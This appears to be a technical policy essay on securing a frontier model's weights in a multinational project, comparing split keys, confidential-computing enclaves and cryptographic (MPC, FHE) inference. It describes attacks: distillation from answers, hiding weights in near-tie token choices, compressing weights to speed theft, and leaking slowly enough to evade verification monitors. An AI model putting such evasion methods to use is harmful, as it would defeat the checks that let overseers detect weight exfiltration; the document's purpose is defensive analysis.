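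If its ministries sent 50,000 requests a day, a host state would collect 16 million answers in less than eleven months, without fraudulent accounts or a break-in. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns through signs such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and near-identical prompts repeated tens of thousands of times. A government's real work would show few of these signs. Detection is incomplete even for companies, because laboratories also buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

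The members can still slow copying and make the copy worse. Anthropic's early estimate is that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK, though nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. The approved image could withhold the model's hidden reasoning and the probabilities behind each word, and a daily quota would limit how many answers each member collects. Das's proposal for controlling releases covers the reasoning and probabilities, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from training on answers they were entitled to.

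Every member already has the encrypted weights file but can't use it without six shares. The host could instead train an imitation on the model's answers. The imitation would run on ordinary servers without shares or a lease, and Anthropic expects such copies to lack the original's safeguards. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitations built only from answers usually perform much worse than the original. The host would get a weaker model, which might still be good enough for its purposes.

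### Hiding the weights in ordinary text

The model's answers could also leak the weights. A model often has two almost equally good choices for the next word. A corrupted program could choose one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1, and a user who knew the rule could recover the weights bit by bit from text that looks normal. If the hardware is sound, this would require a hidden function in the approved image or a flaw that lets an intruder control the running program.

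One defence is to limit how much data can leave the data centre over the network, which caps how much of the weights can be stolen that way. Redwood Research, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggested that the size of the weights might make them easier to protect than most secrets, and *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary limits of this kind on Anthropic's systems. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), text compresses much better than weights, so a limit can be tight without hurting honest users. In the paper's strictest proposal, the strongest model would only answer short questions from a weaker model, using a few bits per answer, and the weaker model would write the text that users read.

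A thief can also compress the weights. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, sixteenfold, and after some retraining it scored nearly as well on a standard knowledge test. They think large models could be compressed 100-fold or more, but for a larger model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked afterwards. Members setting a limit on outgoing data should therefore assume that a thief needs to send only a small fraction of the file.

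The other defence is to check the answers. The model uses random numbers to choose its words, so if the server has to fix those numbers beforehand, a second, trusted server can repeat the request and compare the text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used this method to keep hidden information below 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the model sixteenfold first would cut 200 days to about 12, and compressing it a hundredfold would cut them to two.

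Honest servers don't reproduce each other's text exactly, because tiny numerical differences between GPUs can change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports tests on four models in which between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. A rule based on the earlier work, which raised an alarm at a single very suspicious word, falsely flagged nearly every honest server. The paper's method adds up weaker evidence over many answers and gives more weight to mismatches that weren't near-ties.

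In every trial, the detection method caught an attacker who didn't know the random numbers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms. An attacker who did know them could hide a leak in near-ties between tokens (words or parts of words). On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected through all 250 answers of every trial. Leaking a 1 TB model at that rate would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500, or some 30 answers of the tested length. This is another good reason for the enclave to erase the weight key after loading. It can't erase the private key that protects its own communications, so a slow leak could still expose that key.

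All of this research assumes that whoever runs the building wants to stop the leak, but the host state may not. If it had a corrupted program inside an enclave, that program could write the weights directly to the host's disks instead of hiding them in its answers. A limit inside the approved image wouldn't help, since the intruder already controls that software. To constrain the host, the other members would need their own equipment on every cable out of the servers, guarded by their own people, and would have to run the second server in a different country.

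### Whether a delay of days is worth having

After the last lease ends, the seized servers contain no weights, except for any servers the host paused in time. But the host can keep the machines as long as it wants, and its engineers can attempt the physical attacks on memory that the chip makers don't promise to stop. The members also have to take every seized device off their lists that day, in case the host extracts its signing key. The usual answer to long possession is to guard the site jointly. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access for inspectors can often stand in for technical safeguards that don't exist yet.

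Foreign guards can't hold a building against an army, but supporters of the design argue that it still gives the other members time. Aarne and Petrie see an advantage in agreements that no state can abandon suddenly, because the others get a chance to react. In April 2025 they thought it implausible that a state could win a decisive advantage within hours. If they are right, one day of restricted use is worth little to the host, while the other members could use that day to restart the model elsewhere and put pressure on the host. Forethought lists cutting off GPUs and the lithography machines that make advanced chips among the threats that could bring the United States into a project. The same threats might persuade a host to give the building back. Forethought also thinks that the ability to pause for even a few months during rapid AI progress could be hugely valuable, though it means a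 pause the project chooses for itself.

Sceptics can argue that a government willing to send soldiers has already accepted the diplomatic consequences, so a lease only delays it. Aarne and Petrie themselves note that extracting a model may take just one compromised device, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Such a host needs to compromise only one of the 300 servers, and it can spend years preparing because it has had access to the building from the start.

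The two sides are describing different hosts. A government that had planned the break would copy the weights quietly while still cooperating, and would have no reason to send soldiers until it had the copy. The lease gives the other members no time against that government. But if a new government or a sudden crisis leads to an unplanned seizure, the host's engineers start with unfamiliar machines and have at most a day before the servers erase themselves. They would have to know in advance to pause the servers. The design is worth having for that case, and the members can make a planned break harder by inspecting the servers without notice for signs of tampering.

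## Comparison with enclaves alone and with cryptography alone

Most of the weaknesses described so far arise because the whole model sits in readable form inside a server that the host state can reach. The members could avoid this with cryptographic methods that run the model without ever putting the weights together. Alternatively, they could give up the split key and trust one body to send the weights to enclaves, which would remove the need for votes and the nine key servers. The split key is worth the added complexity only if it protects the weights better than this simpler option, and only while the cryptographic option has too much overhead to be practical.

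### The two alternatives

With enclaves alone, the project still encrypts the weights and checks attestations against an approved configuration, but one body holds the whole key. Commercial products such as Azure's key release work this way. The body could be the company that trained the model, a cloud provider that runs a key vault, or a secretariat that the members set up. A treaty can oblige it to wait for a vote, but no technical barrier stops its staff from releasing the key without one.

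With cryptography alone, the members can use secure multiparty computation (MPC) instead of enclaves. Each member runs a server that holds a share of every weight, and the servers run the model together without any of them seeing a whole weight. Additions are easy because each server can add its own shares without contacting the others. Multiplications are harder, and running a model takes a very large number of them.

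Suppose two servers hold shares of a weight, 6, and of a number derived from the user's prompt, 4, with all arithmetic modulo 17. A dealer has already given them shares of two random numbers, 2 and 9, and of their product, 18, which reduces to 1. The servers together reveal 6 − 2 = 4 and 4 − 9 = −5, which reduces to 12. Nobody can work out the weight or the prompt number from these results as long as the random numbers stay secret. The product of the weight and the prompt number is then 1 + 4 × 9 + 12 × 2 + 4 × 12 = 109, which reduces to 7, as does 6 × 4 = 24. Each server can compute its own share of that sum because it only has to multiply its shares of 9 and 2 by public numbers. The dealer's random numbers can be used only once, so the servers need a fresh supply for every answer.

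Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets one computer do all the work by adding and multiplying encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the holder of the private key can read the result. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further arithmetic, so the computer regularly has to restore it with a slow step called bootstrapping. In a joint project, the members would encrypt the weights and prompts under one public key, split the private key among themselves and decrypt each answer together.

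A dishonest host could abuse that last step. The members can't tell what an encrypted number contains before they decrypt it, so the host could send them a piece of the encrypted weights and claim it was an answer for one of its ministries. The members could demand a mathematical proof that the host had computed the answer correctly. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing such a proof takes about a minute for a model with only 18 million weights, even when the computation isn't encrypted.

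### What confidential mode costs

Splitting the key adds almost no computation to running the model. Recovering the key from six shares takes six multiplications of numbers with up to 78 digits, regardless of the model's size. After that, the server runs as fast as it would with a single key holder, so the only remaining overhead comes from the GPUs' confidential mode.

Confidential mode slows Hopper GPUs only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 and measured 132 tokens a second in ordinary mode and 123 in confidential mode, a loss of about 7%. On the H200 the loss was about 9%. With the 70-billion-weight version, it was about 2% on the H200 and too small to measure on the H100. Some of these researchers work for Phala Network, whose blockchain depends on enclaves, but a group at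 ETH Zurich got similar results. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as they gave the GPU more work at once.

The most detailed figures for Blackwell come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran each test with protection on and off on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs. With protection on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. A project with 300 servers would need to buy about nine more to make up for a 3% loss. Asad and Grunseid work for the vendor Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

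These figures require modified software. With standard software, the loss was 30% to 40%, mainly because each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode and the GPU has to wait while each new token travels back to the CPU. A test program that sent about 180 commands per step took 2.4 times as long per step in confidential mode. Bundling the commands into one cut the slowdown to 4%. The members should build the software changes into the approved image from the start, since adding them later would take a vote.

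Encrypting the links between GPUs also reduces their bandwidth by 10% to 18%. This matters most when the model writes little after reading a prompt. In one series of tests, speed fell by 14% for answers of 256 tokens and by about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode because all the weights must cross the encrypted link from the CPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) made one H100 switch repeatedly between models and found that it handled 45% to 70% more requests with confidential mode off. A joint project would normally keep one model loaded, so it would rarely face this delay. At 3.5 GB a second per GPU, the lower of the rates that Asad and Grunseid measured, eight GPUs loading in parallel would need only about 36 seconds to load a 1 TB model.

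### What MPC and FHE cost

Threshold cryptography protects one 32-byte key once per load, while MPC and FHE have to protect every calculation. For a model that uses each of its trillion weights for every token, that is at least a trillion protected multiplications per token.

Many large models save computation by using only part of their weights for each token. MiniMax-M2.7 uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion. Which weights a model uses depends on the text, so servers that must not learn anything about the text can't be allowed to see which weights are used. The simplest way to ensure this is to compute with all the weights and discard most of the results.

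Researchers have mostly tried to protect the user's prompt from whoever runs the model, but a joint project mainly needs to protect the weights. The FHE system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights unencrypted on the server, as does the one in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025). *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) presents a fast MPC system for two servers that treats the weights as public by default. *PUMA* (2023), an MPC system for three parties, hides both the weights and the prompts, so it comes closest to what the members need. Allen and colleagues still described it as the state of the art in August 2026.

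| Method and model | Set-up | Speed | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode, Llama-3.1-8B (Zhu and colleagues) | One H100, 2024 | 132 tokens a second | No |
| Confidential mode, same model | One H100, 2024 | 123 tokens a second | Yes, if the chips are sound |
| MPC, LLaMA-7B (*PUMA*) | Three parties, 2023 | About 5 minutes per token | Yes |
| MPC, BERT-large (Ma and colleagues) | Two servers, Blackwell GPUs, 2026 | 3.0 seconds for a 128-token text | Not by default |
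| FHE, Llama-3-8B (Fan and colleagues) | One H100, 2026 | 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt | No |

According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most tests of cryptographic methods stop at models about the size of BERT-large. BERT-large is an older model that analyses text but doesn't write it, and it has only about a third of a billion weights.

For models with seven or eight billion weights, MPC and FHE are roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary use. At the lower end, Fan and colleagues' FHE system needed 366 seconds for a pass that takes an unprotected H100 about 0.024 seconds on typical prompts, so it was about 15,000 times slower. PUMA takes five minutes per token, which is about 40,000 times slower than the H100's 132 tokens a second. At the upper end is BumbleBee, a two-party system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts it at about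 8 minutes per token on CPUs, and *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) puts it at nearly 14. The range is rough because the systems ran on different hardware. For BERT-large, the slowdown is probably nearer to a thousand times, since an ordinary GPU runs it in milliseconds.

MPC also has to move a lot of data. For each 128-token text, Ma and colleagues' two servers exchange 2.4 GB and use up 37 GB of one-time keys, which somebody has to generate and deliver beforehand. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 256 GB of one-time keys for a single query to LLaMA2-7B, a small model by today's standards. At a million requests a day, the project would have to deliver about 3 terabytes of these keys every second.

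A joint project would face several further costs that these figures leave out:

- **Secret weights.** *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) compares settings for a small model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins. With the weights and all inputs secret, each server sent 41.5 MB per prediction. With only the drug secret, and a model redesigned to suit, it sent 0.5 MB. In FHE, *MOAI* (2026) gives times for one layer of LLaMA-3-8B, and at least three quarters of that time goes into multiplying encrypted numbers by unencrypted weights. If the weights were encrypted too, each of those multiplications would need an additional step.
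- **Dishonest parties.** PUMA, FuseFSS and Fan and colleagues' system all assume that every server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn secrets on the side. The host state might not follow it. For the small model BERT-Base, Xue and colleagues calculate that protection against cheating servers raises the one-time material from 17.1 GB to 37.6 GB per query.
- **More parties.** If two servers each held a share of the weights, any two colluding members in charge of them could recover the model. To keep the 6-of-9 rule, the members would need a nine-party protocol, and none of these measurements covers one.
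- **Distance.** The servers would have to stand in different countries, because a host with all nine in its building could collect all the shares. The drug model needs 90 rounds of messages when everything is secret. With a delay of a tenth of a second per round, the messages alone would take nine seconds.

### What would have to improve

FHE is getting faster. Fan and colleagues arranged the encrypted numbers better and ran the same model on the same GPU 4.5 times as fast as an adaptation of an earlier method. Five more gains of that size would bring FHE to within about ten times the ordinary running time, at least for unencrypted weights. *Cachemir* (2026) addresses how to reuse earlier results so that the server doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically divides the work among several GPUs, which would shorten the wait without reducing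 the amount of computing.

Progress on MPC has recently been slower. Ma and colleagues beat the best comparable system by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5 and cut the data exchanged by 9% to 16%. The members could wait a few seconds per token for an important answer, but they need a system that hides the weights, withstands a cheating host, works among at least six governments and runs models far larger than eight billion weights. Research is advancing on each of these requirements separately, but nobody has combined them.

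### Training is a separate question

Asad and Grunseid trained models with roughly 40 billion weights on eight B200s, and each training step took 11% to 13% longer in confidential mode. With a lower-precision number format that normally speeds up training, each step took 24% longer. Nearly all of the delay came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, and a large training run uses thousands of GPUs across many servers. That traffic has to pass through the CPUs' protected memory, so the delay for a large run will probably be longer.

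Training a large model entirely under MPC or FHE is not feasible. Training requires all the computation of running the model, plus the calculations that adjust the weights. The weights change at every step, so the servers couldn't prepare them once and reuse them. If training slowed by a factor of 10,000, the lower end of the range for running a model, a 100-day run would take about 2,700 years on the same machines. Allen and colleagues mention MPC training for groups of hospitals or banks that can't share their records, but those models are far smaller.

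A project that ran its model under pure cryptography would still have to train it some other way. The natural choice is attested enclaves, which would split the finished weights into shares and then erase the originals. But a thief who broke into the enclaves during training would get the model, however the members ran it afterwards.

### What each party could obtain

The table below assumes that, with enclaves alone, a company in the host state runs the key service. For cryptography alone, it assumes a future MPC protocol among nine servers, one in each member state, that withstands cheating and needs six shares to reveal the weights.

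| Possible cheater | Enclaves alone | Split key and enclaves | Cryptography alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with stolen disks | Nothing without the one key | Nothing without six key shares | Nothing without the disks of six members |
| Whoever corrupts a key service | The weights | One useless share | One useless share, since each member's server is its own |
| One member acting alone before any release | The weights, if the key service is in its territory | One useless share | One useless share |
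| Host that breaks into a running chip | The weights | The weights | Its own share |
| Chip maker that vouches for a false chip | The weights | The weights, if six members send their shares to it | Nothing |
| Host that seizes the building with sound chips | Use of the model, for as long as the key service allows | Use of the model until the lease ends | Nothing, since the model stops |
| Four members together | Nothing | The power to stop the model | The power to stop the model |
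| Six members together | Nothing, unless they control the key service | The weights | The weights |
| Permitted user who trains on the answers | An imitation | An imitation | An imitation |

Splitting the key strengthens a defence that already works against a thief with stolen disks, because the thief would have to steal key shares from six governments instead of the key from one key service.

Splitting the key makes a larger difference when the key service is corrupt or when one member acts alone before any release. A single corrupt service can give the key away without the members' consent. If one company in the United States holds the key, the American government can try to force it to hand over the key on the day the model is finished. If the key is split, that government has one share and needs five more. The split also protects each new version of the model until the members release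 it, even if the host has already stolen the previous one.

Splitting the key gives no advantage once a thief can break the chips. Attacks such as TEE.fail reach the weights, or forge the attestation that releases them, whether one company or nine governments sent the key. A dishonest chip maker is nearly as bad because it can vouch for a fake enclave, though Allen and colleagues point out that it couldn't necessarily read an enclave that was already running. The members' list of recorded chip keys helps against fake enclaves but not against a backdoor in a listed chip.

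A split key is also worse than a single key holder in that four governments, or a long failure of their key servers, can stop the model for everybody. If the members trust each other and mainly fear outsiders, one well-guarded key service in a neutral country might suit them better.

Pure cryptography protects better against the parties that can defeat the enclaves. A host that opened its own server would find only one share of each weight, which is useless by itself. The design doesn't rely on a chip maker's attestation, so forging one would gain an attacker nothing. The members still depend on their computers. If six of the nine servers contained chips with the same hidden backdoor, the chips' maker could collect six shares. The members could reduce this risk by buying from different makers, which would not help in the enclave design.

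The members would also keep control over the model while it ran. If four of them withdrew, their servers would stop taking part and the model would stop at the next token. Stopping it wouldn't require a lease, a trustworthy clock or the host's cooperation. But six members would have to keep their servers working and connected for every token, whereas with a lease, six members would only have to renew once or twice a day.

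Neither design stops six members who agree to cheat. Allen and colleagues note that MPC depends on the parties not colluding, much as enclaves depend on trust in the manufacturer. Six governments could combine their MPC shares of the weights as easily as their shares of a key. They might not even need to decrypt a file, because their servers would already hold the shares. Both designs also leave a permitted user able to train an imitation on the model's answers, though at MPC's five minutes per token, collecting enough answers would take a very long time.

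### MPC between enclaves of different makers

The members could run MPC on two servers in different countries, one with Intel's enclave and one with AMD's. A host that broke its own server's enclave would get only one share of each weight, and would also have to break the other maker's enclave in the other country to recover the weights. Attestation would also show that both servers ran the agreed program, so the members could use faster MPC protocols that assume honest behaviour. An attacker would have to break an enclave to cheat.

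This is the strongest of the mixed designs, but it has as much overhead as MPC. Xue and colleagues try to reduce that overhead with a small trusted module beside each GPU. The two modules attest to each other and generate the one-time keys locally, so nobody has to send them. An earlier version of this design cut the time for a BERT-Base query from 18.8 seconds to 1.42 seconds and the one-time data from 17.1 GB to 0.1 GB. Their own version also withstands a cheating host and takes about 3.8 seconds. These times come from a performance model because nobody has built the chip.

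With the shortcut, the joint project loses the protection it wants from MPC. A module that generated the random numbers also knows them, so it can subtract them from the masked values and read the secrets. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their modules see the inputs and that the design moves trust to the modules without removing it. If the weights were secret, a compromised module could recover them in the same way. To prevent this, another party, such as a server in a third member state, would have to generate the random numbers, and the project would again have to deliver hundreds of gigabytes per query.

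### Protecting only a small part of the model

Protecting only the most sensitive parts of a model would also reduce the slowdown. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a system that keeps those parts of a language model in an Intel enclave and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU. It produced 8.4 tokens a second, which was 4.7 times as fast as running everything in the enclave but about half as fast as the GPU alone. This suits a joint project poorly, because the host could read everything on the ordinary GPU, and a GPU in confidential mode loses only a few percent of its speed.

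The members could instead keep all but a small part of the model in confidential GPUs and run that part under MPC on their own servers. A thief who broke the enclave would still lack it. How much this protects the model depends on how hard the missing part is to replace. A host with 99% of the weights and permission to query the full model could train a substitute for the remaining 1%, which should be far easier than training an imitation from nothing. No published measurement shows how much easier.

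Fine-tuning can produce a small, separate set of weights to protect with cryptography. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights alone and adds small matrices to them. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* reports an FHE method for such models that takes 1.61 seconds per token when it processes 1,000 tokens together. The matrices had a rank of 8, a measure of their size, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the rank. At that rate, full matrices with a rank of 4,096, as in an eight-billion-weight Llama, would take about 14 minutes per token, so the method's speed comes almost entirely from protecting so few weights.

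Fine-tuning is also when developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. If the members protected only those added matrices, a thief who broke the enclave would get the original model without that refusal training. The members would do better to protect a part that the model can't work without, such as a few of its middle layers. Each token would then require a round trip between the GPUs and the members' servers, and the members would again incur the overhead of MPC with secret weights, though only on a few percent of the model.
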